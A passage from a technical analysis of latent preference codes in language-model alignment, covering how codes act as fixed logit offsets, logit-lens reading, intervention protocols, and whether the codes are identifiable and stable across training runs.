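Each code therefore amounts to a fixed list of bonuses and penalties, one for each word in the vocabulary.

Suppose the next word can only be "Sure", "Perhaps" or "No", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that a code adds 1.5 to the score of "Perhaps" and nothing to the others.

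| | "Sure" | "Perhaps" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the code | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with the code | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The odds of "Perhaps" against "Sure" rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. For a given hidden state, this factor is the same whether the question concerns cooking or tax law, but the change in probability depends on the starting scores. If "Sure" had started with a score of 6, the code would have raised the probability of "Perhaps" only from 0.7% to 2.9%, so it would rarely change the answer.

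This is a known difficulty with steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) warns that adding the same vector to every input can correct some inputs too much and others too little. It instead scales the vector by how far each input already lies along it. LPC also scales its codes by prompt, but it learns the weights from preference pairs, and its objective does nothing to even out the effect.

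The offsets also determine how a code ranks two finished answers. Let b(v) be a code's offset for word v, and let p_t be the model's probabilities at position t without the code. Adding the code at full weight changes the log-probability of an answer y by

Σ_t [ b(y_t) − log A_t ], where A_t = Σ_v p_t(v) exp(b(v))

The first term adds up the bonuses of the answer's words, regardless of their order, and the second is a correction that depends on the context. In the example, log A is 0.62, so an answer with "Perhaps" at that point gains 0.88 and one with "Sure" loses 0.62. Under DPO with β at 0.1, this difference of 1.5 moves the reward gap by 0.15, which would raise the probability of preferring the "Perhaps" answer from 50% to 54%. Ten such differences would raise it to 82%. A code can therefore strongly influence which answer the model ranks higher just by favouring certain words.

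The derivation assumes that the model applies only W after adding z. Llama and Mistral models also normalise the hidden state before the output layer. If LPC adds z before that step, the model divides both Wh and Wz by a number that depends on the context. A code would still favour the same words in the same proportions, but more strongly in some contexts than in others.

### What a fixed offset can achieve

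Some preference factors are closely tied to particular words or characters. A code could make answers more tentative by promoting "may" and "perhaps", produce more refusals by promoting "Sorry" as an opening, or add lists by promoting bullet characters.

Length is also easy to change, because a model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. If a model had a constant 1% chance of stopping after each word, its answers would average 100 words. A code that doubled the odds of stopping would cut the average to about 50, and this would take an offset of only 0.69.

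Truthfulness is much harder because the true word changes from one question to the next. A code that raises "Yes" relative to "No" helps with "Is a whale a mammal?" but hurts with "Is a whale a fish?" The prior network could give the two questions different blends of codes, but then it would have to compute the answers itself, and the codes would stand for "yes" and "no" instead of truthfulness. Correct arithmetic is harder still, since it needs different words at each step of one answer while z stays fixed.

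Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out when a fixed offset is enough. They study an even simpler device than LPC, a single list of offsets that applies to every prompt. For each possible next word v, they consider the average of exp(reward/τ) over the ways the text might continue, where τ sets how strongly the reward counts. The logarithm of this average is the ideal offset for v at that point. One fixed list δ works perfectly if

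ideal offset for v after this text = δ(v) + c(text so far)

The value of one word relative to another has to be the same everywhere. The term c doesn't affect these relative values because it raises the value of every word equally.

When this holds only approximately, their lower bound on the gain in reward includes a cost of

R ε √(T/8)

R is the range of possible rewards, ε is the largest distance between the ideal offsets and the fixed ones, and T is the length of the text. With R = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 for a text of 8 tokens and 0.5 for one of 800. This is the worst case, so a high bound doesn't mean that a fixed offset will fail on long answers. Cohen and colleagues report gains on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, but they note that a list of fixed offsets can learn cues for formatting and for when to stop, and cannot determine which reasoning steps are necessary.

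An offset can still change the substance of an answer indirectly, because every word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, provide the closest test of a vector in LPC's position. They froze the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added at the last layer. This vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

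The vector worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt, the unmodified model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's benefit. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured opening was "Step". When that model always chose its most probable word, adding "Step" to the prompt helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector keeps altering scores after the first word.

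Someone who saw only the accuracy figures could have called this vector "correct reasoning". LPC's gains in mathematics could have a similar explanation. Different training runs might also produce different openings, which could contribute to the wide spread between runs on GSM8K. This is speculation, but comparing the first words of the answers from each run would be a quick check.

Where the vector enters the network also matters. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the behaviours that steering can shift. Such steering typically adds a vector at an earlier layer, so later layers can turn it into different words in different contexts. Sinii and colleagues got a larger gain from a vector at the second-to-last layer than from one at the last, and much of the difference came from the processing in between.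 Adding LPC's codes one layer earlier might let them represent subtler factors, but their effects would no longer follow from a simple formula.

### Reading a code as a list of words

The offsets are simple enough that one can describe a code by sorting the vocabulary by W e_k and reading the words at the top and bottom. This technique, called the logit lens, usually only approximates a vector's effect, because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the output. For LPC it is exact, apart from the normalisation step.

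*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) applies the technique to vectors trained for grade-school mathematics. A language model sorted the 50 tokens that each vector promoted most into topics. The topics were programming terms at layer 2, words for checking and validating at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. These topics are plausible, but lists from random vectors should be sorted the same way for comparison, as with the random baselines for feature names.

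LPC's codes also need a correction before anyone reads them. The mixture weights sum to one, so adding the same vector a to every code always adds exactly a to z:

Σ_k c_k (e_k + a) = z + a

The rest of the network trains with the codes and can learn to cancel this shared part. For instance, every code might appear to promote "Sorry" while the rest of the network lowers the score of "Sorry" by the same amount. Subtracting the average z from each code before multiplying by W removes the shared part and leaves what distinguishes that code from the average.

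Even a corrected list can mislead, because a word with a large bonus may be so improbable that the model never writes it. Sinii and colleagues also measured how much their vector changed each word's probability at each position in the answer, over 1,000 prompts, and found that the effect was concentrated on the first word. The logit lens and the probability measurements agreed that the vector's top word was "To". In the Llama model, the vector did not align closely with any single word, and the probability changes were more informative.

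A list of the words a code promotes is most useful for predicting how the code will change answers. If a code promotes "may", "might" and "consult", researchers would expect more cautious answers and can record that prediction before generating any. A list of unrelated fragments would give no basis for a prediction, though the code might still have a consistent effect.

### Codes in earlier dialogue systems

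Researchers tested text generation with discrete codes well before LPC. Gong and colleagues cite one such system, from *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018). It represents a reply with a few discrete variables, sets their values based on the conversation so far, and then generates the reply.

Zhao and colleagues required a code to mean the same thing in every conversation, so that people could work out its meaning by reading the replies that share it. They therefore trained the network that assigns codes on replies without the preceding conversation. They argued that the more common design, in which a code helps to predict the reply given the context, produces codes whose meaning depends on the context. LPC is closer to that design, because both of its networks receive the prompt. Its codes shift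 the odds between words equally in every context, but the same word can express different things, such as when "perhaps" expresses caution in medical advice and politeness in an invitation.

They also found that combining the ordinary variational bound with Gumbel-softmax left the codes with no information about the text. LPC uses the same combination, although its small KL weight and learned prior make this failure less likely.

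To test what the codes meant, two experts named each one after reading five sentences that shared it. Crowdworkers then judged whether other sentences with the same code fitted its name, and they found that 71% to 75% did, depending on the model version. The sentences came from conversations about navigation, weather and scheduling, which have a much narrower range of possible meanings than UltraFeedback.

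They then fed each generated reply back to the network that assigns codes, to check whether it carried the intended code. Across three datasets, the network recovered the intended code from 85% to 94% of replies by one version of the model and 57% to 92% of replies by the other. Adding a loss term that penalised mismatches raised every figure, in one case from 85% to 95%. This shows that the generator used the codes, but it is weaker evidence about what they mean, because the network that checked the replies had also defined the codes. The system also chose codes that suited each conversation, so the test doesn't show what an unsuitable code would do.

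One of their examples comes closer to such a test, because each reply to the same question matched the name of the code used. When a user asked where a friend lived, a code for giving information about a location led to "Tom is at 753 University Ave", while a code for giving information about the user led to the user's own home address.

LPC allows a similar consistency check. The generator would write one answer under code 7 and another under the usual blend, and the posterior network would then receive the first as the preferred answer and the second as the rejected one. If the posterior network gave code 7 the most weight, the code's role there would at least match its role in the generator.

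### A protocol for generating answers under each code

The measure of success has to cover whole answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference, the gap between the scores of a word that shows a behaviour and a word that shows its opposite. An LPC code by construction changes this gap by the same amount for every prompt (again leaving normalisation aside), so every code would look perfectly reliable by this measure.

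A fuller test could run as follows:

1. Use one set of prompts to form predictions from each code's word list, and keep another 300 for the test, 50 from each of UltraFeedback's six sources.
2. Answer every test prompt with the usual blend, with each of the 32 codes alone, and with ten random vectors.
3. Have judges who don't know which condition produced an answer rate it on six factors, such as accuracy, caution and warmth.
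4. Count words, headings and list items automatically.
5. Repeat the test at several strengths for any code that seems to have a clear effect.

The random vectors should move z as far from its usual value as the codes do. Any large enough shift in z will change the answers, often for the worse, so a change alone is not evidence that a code has a meaning. But a random vector may have little effect because it barely changes the scores of likely words. A second set, scaled to change the next-word probabilities as much as the codes do, would give a stricter comparison.

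The results would form a table with one row per condition. In this invented extract, the ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Accuracy | Caution | Warmth | Words | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual blend | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 210 | 35% |
| Code 7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 215 | 34% |
| Code 12 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 390 | 81% |
| Random vectors (average) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 205 | 36% |

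Code 7 raises caution and leaves everything else almost unchanged, as a code for caution should. Code 12 raises all three ratings, but it also nearly doubles the length and adds lists to most answers. Its higher accuracy rating may only mean that judges like long answers with lists. Comparing answers of similar length and checking the facts directly would both help to show whether the answers are more accurate.

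With 32 codes and six factors, testing every code against the usual blend takes 192 comparisons. If no code had any effect, about ten of them would still be significant at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by 192 and accepts only p-values below 0.00026. If the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of one rating point, 300 prompts would be enough to detect an average change of about 0.2 points at that threshold. Testing only the effects predicted from the word lists would need a much milder correction. It would also be more convincing, because the predictions could have failed.

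Graded strengths show whether the effect grows steadily. Let s be the strength for code k:

weights = (1 − s) × usual weights + s × (all weight on code k)

The offsets change in proportion to s. In the earlier example, if the usual blend adds nothing to these three words, "Perhaps" has a probability of 0.24 at zero strength, 0.41 at half strength and 0.59 at full strength. Whole answers won't change this smoothly, since one early word can change everything after it. But if caution rises at half strength and falls at full strength, the code is a poor control for caution.

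Full strength may also be far outside the range used in training. If a code's weight never exceeds 0.3 on real prompts, setting it to 1 more than triples its usual maximum, and garbled answers would tell us little about what the code normally does. If the Gumbel-softmax temperature was low, however, blends close to a single code were common in training. Recording the highest weight each code reaches on real prompts would show which strengths are realistic.

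The test has to apply codes to prompts that would not normally select them, so some unfamiliar combinations are unavoidable. A code that normally appears on mathematics prompts might add numbered steps to a recipe or insert equations into a letter of condolence. If the text stays fluent, the first result would suggest a preference for structured answers, and the second would suggest that the code only marks a topic.

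### Steering the experts of a reward model

Wang and colleagues intervened in this way on their mixture-of-experts reward models. They trained ten-expert models on RPR, where each pair of answers comes with two attributes that favour opposite answers. Each training prompt described the attribute that applied, but the researchers did not assign attributes to experts.

They then tested 17 of the 40 attributes, those with more than 50 test examples. For each one, they picked the expert whose 100 highest-weighted validation examples most often involved that attribute. They removed the attribute's description from the test prompts so only the intervention could indicate which preference applied. Then they set the chosen expert's weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and rescaled the other weights to fill the remainder.

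Two measures compare the result with the model's choices when the expert has no weight:

- Desired flip rate: of the pairs the model got wrong without the expert, the share it gets right with the expert.
- Undesired flip rate: of the pairs the model got right without the expert, the share it gets wrong with the expert.

The sparse model, which has the added loss terms, had the highest desired flip rate, averaging 4.2 points above the best competing model. The rate rose steadily with the chosen expert's weight and exceeded 60% when that expert had all the weight. Wang and colleagues describe the undesired flip rate as low.

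At full weight, the chosen expert alone determines the choice. An expert that always agreed with the others would have a desired flip rate of 0%, and one that guessed at random would have about 50%. A rate just above 60% is therefore only moderately impressive by itself. The undesired flip rate matters just as much, because random guessing would also make half of the correct choices wrong. If the model starts with 50% accuracy, a desired rate of 60% and an undesired rate of 20% would raise its accuracy to 70%. With an undesired rate of 50%, accuracy would rise only to 55%.

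Wang and colleagues also repeated the intervention with randomly chosen experts. In the sparse model, this reversed a substantial share of the wrong choices because the experts disagree with one another. Choosing the expert by its link to the attribute reversed a larger share, and only this additional improvement is evidence that the link indicates the expert's role.

The experiment is the best available evidence that changing a component's weight can shift preferences in a predicted direction. But it doesn't show that each expert represents one factor. With 17 attributes and ten experts, some experts must have been the target for more than one attribute. Both flip rates also use only pairs for the attribute being tested, so they don't show whether an expert chosen for humour also changes the model's choices about clarity. Testing every expert on every attribute would take 170 comparisons,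 using models and data that Wang and colleagues already have.

The same measurement would work on LPC without generating text. A researcher would change a code's weight, recompute the probabilities of two stored answers and check whether their ranking changes. UltraFeedback pairs whose separate ratings conflict would suit this test. Increasing the weight of a truthfulness code should reverse the ranking in favour of the more truthful answer, but have little effect on pairs that differ only in helpfulness.

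Changing a reward model's choice does not by itself change what a language model writes, so Wang and colleagues tested whether training on an adapted reward model does. They adapted their reward model to creativity and, separately, to scientific rigour, then used each version to train Llama3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. A language model then compared each trained model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the unadapted reward. The table gives each side's share of wins; the rest were ties.

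| Reward adapted to | Wins on the attribute (adapted / unadapted) | Wins on overall quality (adapted / unadapted) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53.0% / 45.5% | 52.5% / 45.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 52.0% / 44.5% | 52.5% / 45.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the adapted rewards moved the answers towards the intended attributes. Both results point that way, but 200 comparisons are too few to establish it. A lead of 53.0% to 45.5% is 106 wins to 91, and the 95% interval for the 7.5-point lead runs from about −6 to 21. Detecting a true lead of that size four times out of five would take roughly 1,400 prompts. The lead on overall quality was also nearly as large as the lead on the attribute, so the adapted models may have written slightly better answers, or answers more to the judge's taste, instead of more creative or more rigorous ones.

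## Whether the same codes would be learned again

Intervening on a code shows its effect in only one trained model. If retraining produced codes with different effects, a name such as "caution" for code 7 would apply only to the first model. This could happen even if that model fits the data well.

### Different codes with the same predictions

The mildest kind of non-uniqueness is in how the codes are numbered. Swapping codes 3 and 7, along with the matching outputs of the prior and posterior networks, changes nothing, and 32 codes can be numbered in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) ways. The only harm is that two runs can't be compared by code number.

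Blending creates a more serious problem, because many different sets of codes can produce the same blends. Gong and colleagues mix their codes with non-negative weights that sum to one, so every blend lies inside a shape whose corners are the codes, and shapes with other corners can contain the same blends. Suppose code 1 represents pure brevity, code 2 represents pure caution, and every prompt gives each code a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. We could replace code 1 with a vector that is 80% brevity and 20% caution, and code 2 with the reverse. To get the same blend as before, a prompt with weight b on brevity would then need weight (b − 0.2) / 0.6 on the new first code.

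| Weight on the pure brevity code | Weight on the new first code |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 |

The two codebooks produce the same blends, so the model's ordinary answers are also the same. But an answer generated under the first code alone would be purely brief with one codebook and partly cautious with the other.

The equivalence is exact only if the model uses the weights directly. LPC adds random noise to its weights, so moving the corners also changes how much z varies. Its KL term also compares the probabilities of codes rather than the blends themselves. These details may favour one set of corners over another, but they are no reason to expect the favoured corners to match human factors.

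Low-rank reward models with unconstrained weights have the most freedom. Their reward is e(x, y)ᵀVw, where the columns of V are the shared directions and w holds one person's weights. Take any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR, and replace every w with R⁻¹w. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw

so no prediction changes. Eldagla and colleagues point out that their penalties also depend only on such products, which means that the whole training objective stays the same.

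For example, let the two columns be "helpful" and "safe", and replace them with their sum and their difference (helpful minus safe).

| Person | Weights on "helpful" and "safe" | Weights on the sum and the difference |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Second | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

For the first person, 2 × (helpful + safe) + 1 × (helpful − safe) gives 3 × helpful + 1 × safe, as before. One run could learn the original columns and another something like "general quality" and "helpfulness at the expense of safety", and both would fit every preference pair equally well.

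A suitable R can also give a column any cosine with a named concept. When separate axes are needed, Eldagla and colleagues suggest taking the principal axes of people's deviations from the population and applying varimax, a rotation that gives each axis a few large entries and many small ones. The same deviations then always produce the same axes, but those axes may not match the qualities people have in mind.

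LPC and LoRe do not allow negative weights, so the second person could not have a weight of −0.5 in either. This constraint rules out many changes of basis, but the replacement of corners described above is still possible.

### An impossibility result and its limits

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. A disentangled representation is one in which each learned variable follows a single factor, such as the position of an object in an image. Their theorem assumes at least two continuous factors that are independent of each other:

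p(z) = p(z_1) · p(z_2) · … · p(z_d), with d > 1

Under this assumption, infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model that starts from f(z) and undoes f before producing its output generates exactly the same data as the original model, so no method that receives only the data can determine which model is right.

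Sums and differences are again an example. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, so are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The same works for other distributions if one converts each variable to a normal one, rotates the pair and converts back.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to LPC. If each prompt used exactly one of 32 codes, there would be no density, and the only one-to-one functions on the codes would be renumberings. Mixture weights are continuous, but they sum to one, so they cannot be independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. LPC also predicts its codes from an observed prompt. This extra information might exclude some alternatives, but showing that it excludes enough would require a separate proof.

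However, discreteness alone does not guarantee that the factors can be recovered. Suppose that answers are short or long and formal or informal, with all four combinations equally common. Let "match" be true for answers that are either short and formal or long and informal. Length and match are also independent and evenly split, and together they determine formality, so a model could use match in place of formality. If 70% of answers were formal, match would depend on length, and requiring independent factors could rule out match. Whether discrete factors can be recovered therefore depends on details of the data that nobody can check before knowing the factors.

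Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the variational bound, did not reliably identify the good runs. The percentages may not carry over from images to preferences, but the results give reason to doubt that LPC's validation loss would identify the run whose codes best match human factors.

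### What single comparisons leave out

Preference pairs also contain much less information than images. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each annotator makes one choice, and the data don't record who made it.

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Chosen as best of three (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% / 0% / 50% |
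| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

No number of anonymous comparisons can separate these populations, but asking people to choose the best of three can do so quickly.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version. They assume that a person's reward is bᵀψ(x, y), where ψ lists known features of the prompt and answer and b holds the person's weights. If half of the population has weights b and the other half has −b, then for any difference t in reward,

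0.5 · sigmoid(t) + 0.5 · sigmoid(−t) = 0.5

This ambiguity can also arise when the two groups differ in size. If 60% of people like detail and 40% dislike it equally strongly, the more detailed answer wins with probability 0.6 · sigmoid(t) + 0.4 · sigmoid(−t), which equals 0.4 + 0.2 · sigmoid(t). If 20% like detail and 80% don't care about it, the probability is 0.2 · sigmoid(t) + 0.8 · 0.5, which also equals 0.4 + 0.2 · sigmoid(t). A developer who saw only the pairs could not tell whether more detailed answers would annoy 40% of people or nobody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that even the average reward across users cannot be learned from anonymous preferences.

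Three-way choices remove this ambiguity under certain conditions. With at least three options, the probability of choosing answer y is

exp(r(y)) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j))

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It shows that one choice from each of infinitely many people determines the full distribution of b if:

- the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails (normal and uniform distributions qualify);
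- the features of the answers vary freely in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are independent of the prompts and answers they see;
- each person chooses from at least three answers.

The third condition fails if people write their own prompts and their goals affect what they ask. The theorem also assumes the features are known, but LPC learns its own, so the theorem would not guarantee unique codes.

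Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea by simulating three personalities choosing between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of them had exactly opposite weights. Each simulated user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating which type each user belongs to and training one model per type. The table gives accuracy for each personality, in per cent.

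| Training | First | Its opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed pair, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the last row remained. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, because choosing the best of three phrases amounts to two comparisons. The table doesn't report the spread over runs, so the 1.7-point fall for the third personality could be noise.

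LPC has a single annotator, GPT-4, but the same ambiguity arises if two opposed factors each determine half of the choices on similar prompts. UltraFeedback has ratings for all four answers to each prompt, so training on the choice of the best answer would need no new annotation. This would test whether choosing among more answers makes the codes more stable.

### Conditions that restore uniqueness

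The usual reply to Locatello and colleagues' theorem is that real methods use information or assumptions that the theorem leaves out. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists these as implicit supervision, explicit supervision and inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others.

Sparsity is one such assumption. If every code appears alone on at least one prompt, and no code is a blend of the others, then the codes are the corners of the smallest shape that contains all the blends. Any codebook that meets this condition for the same blends must therefore have the same codes. Those codes can still fail to match distinct preferences. In the earlier example, no prompt gave brevity more than 70% of the weight, so one code would be 70% brevity and 30% caution, and the other would be 30% brevity and 70% caution.

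Sparsity can also select a basis in a low-rank model. A person who cares only about helpfulness has weights of 1 and 0 on "helpful" and "safe", but 0.5 and 0.5 on their sum and difference. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would favour "helpful" and "safe" if many people were like this, but the sum and difference if most people either wanted both qualities or wanted one at the expense of the other. Sparsity therefore recovers the right factors only if real choices usually depend on few of them.

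Experiments with sparse reward experts give some evidence that the same codes would be learned again. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Reddit questions, the sparse model's coverage of the four hidden categories averaged 1.00 over three runs. Since 1.00 is the maximum, all four categories must have reappeared in every run. The conventional mixture averaged 0.67. But coverage depends only on which prompts the router sends to each expert, so two runs could both produce a cooking expert, yet the two experts could rank cooking answers differently.

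A few labels can determine the basis directly. In the two-factor example, pairs marked with the safer answer would show which combination of the two columns predicts safety. In some of the labelled pairs, the safer answer must be the less helpful one because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, no method can separate perfectly correlated factors. Each factor also needs its own labels, so this works only for factors somebody has already thought of.

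Several choices from one person help because they are linked. In the population with opposed rankings, half of the people prefer both A to B and B to C. If everyone were indifferent and chose at random, only a quarter would make both choices. With enough pairs, one can solve for a person's weights from

bᵀ(ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)) = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that this person prefers A. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the solution is unique if the person's pairs differ in enough ways to span every dimension of ψ. That takes at least as many pairs as there are dimensions, and more in practice, since a single choice doesn't reveal p. For vectors with 4,096 entries, it would take thousands of pairs per person, while PRISM typically provides about 15. Low-rank models need far fewer, but extra choices determine only a person's combined direction, Vw. The separate columns of V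 remain as arbitrary as before.

Asking someone the same question twice provides different information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50/50 split on one question could come from people who each choose inconsistently, from two firm camps, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. They measure lasting disagreement, τ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

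τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person contradicts themselves)

If two people disagree 50% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is 0.8, so most of the disagreement is lasting. Letting people abstain then shows how many have no preference. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent for a given person, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would inflate τ. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method can establish that there are lasting differences for codes to represent, but not what those differences are.

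### A stability test for learned codes

Since none of these conditions is guaranteed for LPC, the practical approach is to retrain it and compare the codes. Comparing vectors directly would be misleading, because two training runs can represent the same effect differently. A better test matches codes by what they do:

1. Train five models on the same data with different seeds, and another five on different random halves of the prompts.
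2. For each code, raise its weight by a small fixed amount and record how the reward gap changes on 1,000 held-out pairs.
3. Correlate these changes for every code in one run with those for every code in another, which gives a 32 × 32 table.
4. Use half of the held-out pairs to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and the other half to measure how well the matched codes agree.
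5. Check whether matched codes also gain weight on the same prompts.

The result needs a baseline that also searches for the best matches. Matching codes at random is too easy to beat, because searching can produce high correlations even between codes that have nothing in common. If each code's effects on 500 pairs were independent random numbers, the closest of 32 candidates would correlate at only about 0.09. But if those effects varied along just ten independent directions, the closest of 32 random candidates would correlate at about 0.6, even on new pairs.

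A stricter baseline replaces the second run's codes with random mixtures of themselves and repeats the matching. The mixtures span the same space, so if the real codes match no better than the mixtures, the two runs have learned the same space but not the same individual codes. Correlating the two models' overall reward gaps would also help. A correlation of 0.95 between these gaps but only 0.3 between matched codes would mean that the model's behaviour is stable across runs but its individual codes, and so any names given to them, are not.

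### Published results on stability

Eldagla and colleagues report the most detailed results for a latent preference model, but their results cover combined directions, not separate columns. They trained their model on data from 941 annotators in Community Alignment and compared the population direction across runs.

| What changed between runs | Training steps | Average cosine between directions |
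|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1,500 | 0.82 |
| Random seed | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| Split into training and test data | 10,000 | 0.865 |
| Annotators (two separate halves) | not given | 0.372 |

After 1,500 steps, the cosines between seeds ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, which looked like several distinct solutions. Longer training removed nearly all of this variation but raised accuracy only from 68.0% to 68.1%, so accuracy barely showed that the direction had not converged. Gong and colleagues train LPC for a single pass over the data, so its codes could also differ between seeds because training ended too early.

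The directions learned from the two halves of the annotators were quite different, with a cosine similarity of 0.372, though this is still far above the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions in this space. Their scores on held-out pairs were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.924. The first half's direction also predicted the second half's choices almost as well as the second half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%).

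Directions for individual users were as stable as the population direction, with average cosines of 0.9998 across seeds and 0.865 across splits. But each user's direction was nearly identical to the population's, so this stability is not evidence of stable personal tastes. LPC's codes could also appear stable just because they all shared one large effect, so the stability test has to measure what distinguishes each code from the rest.
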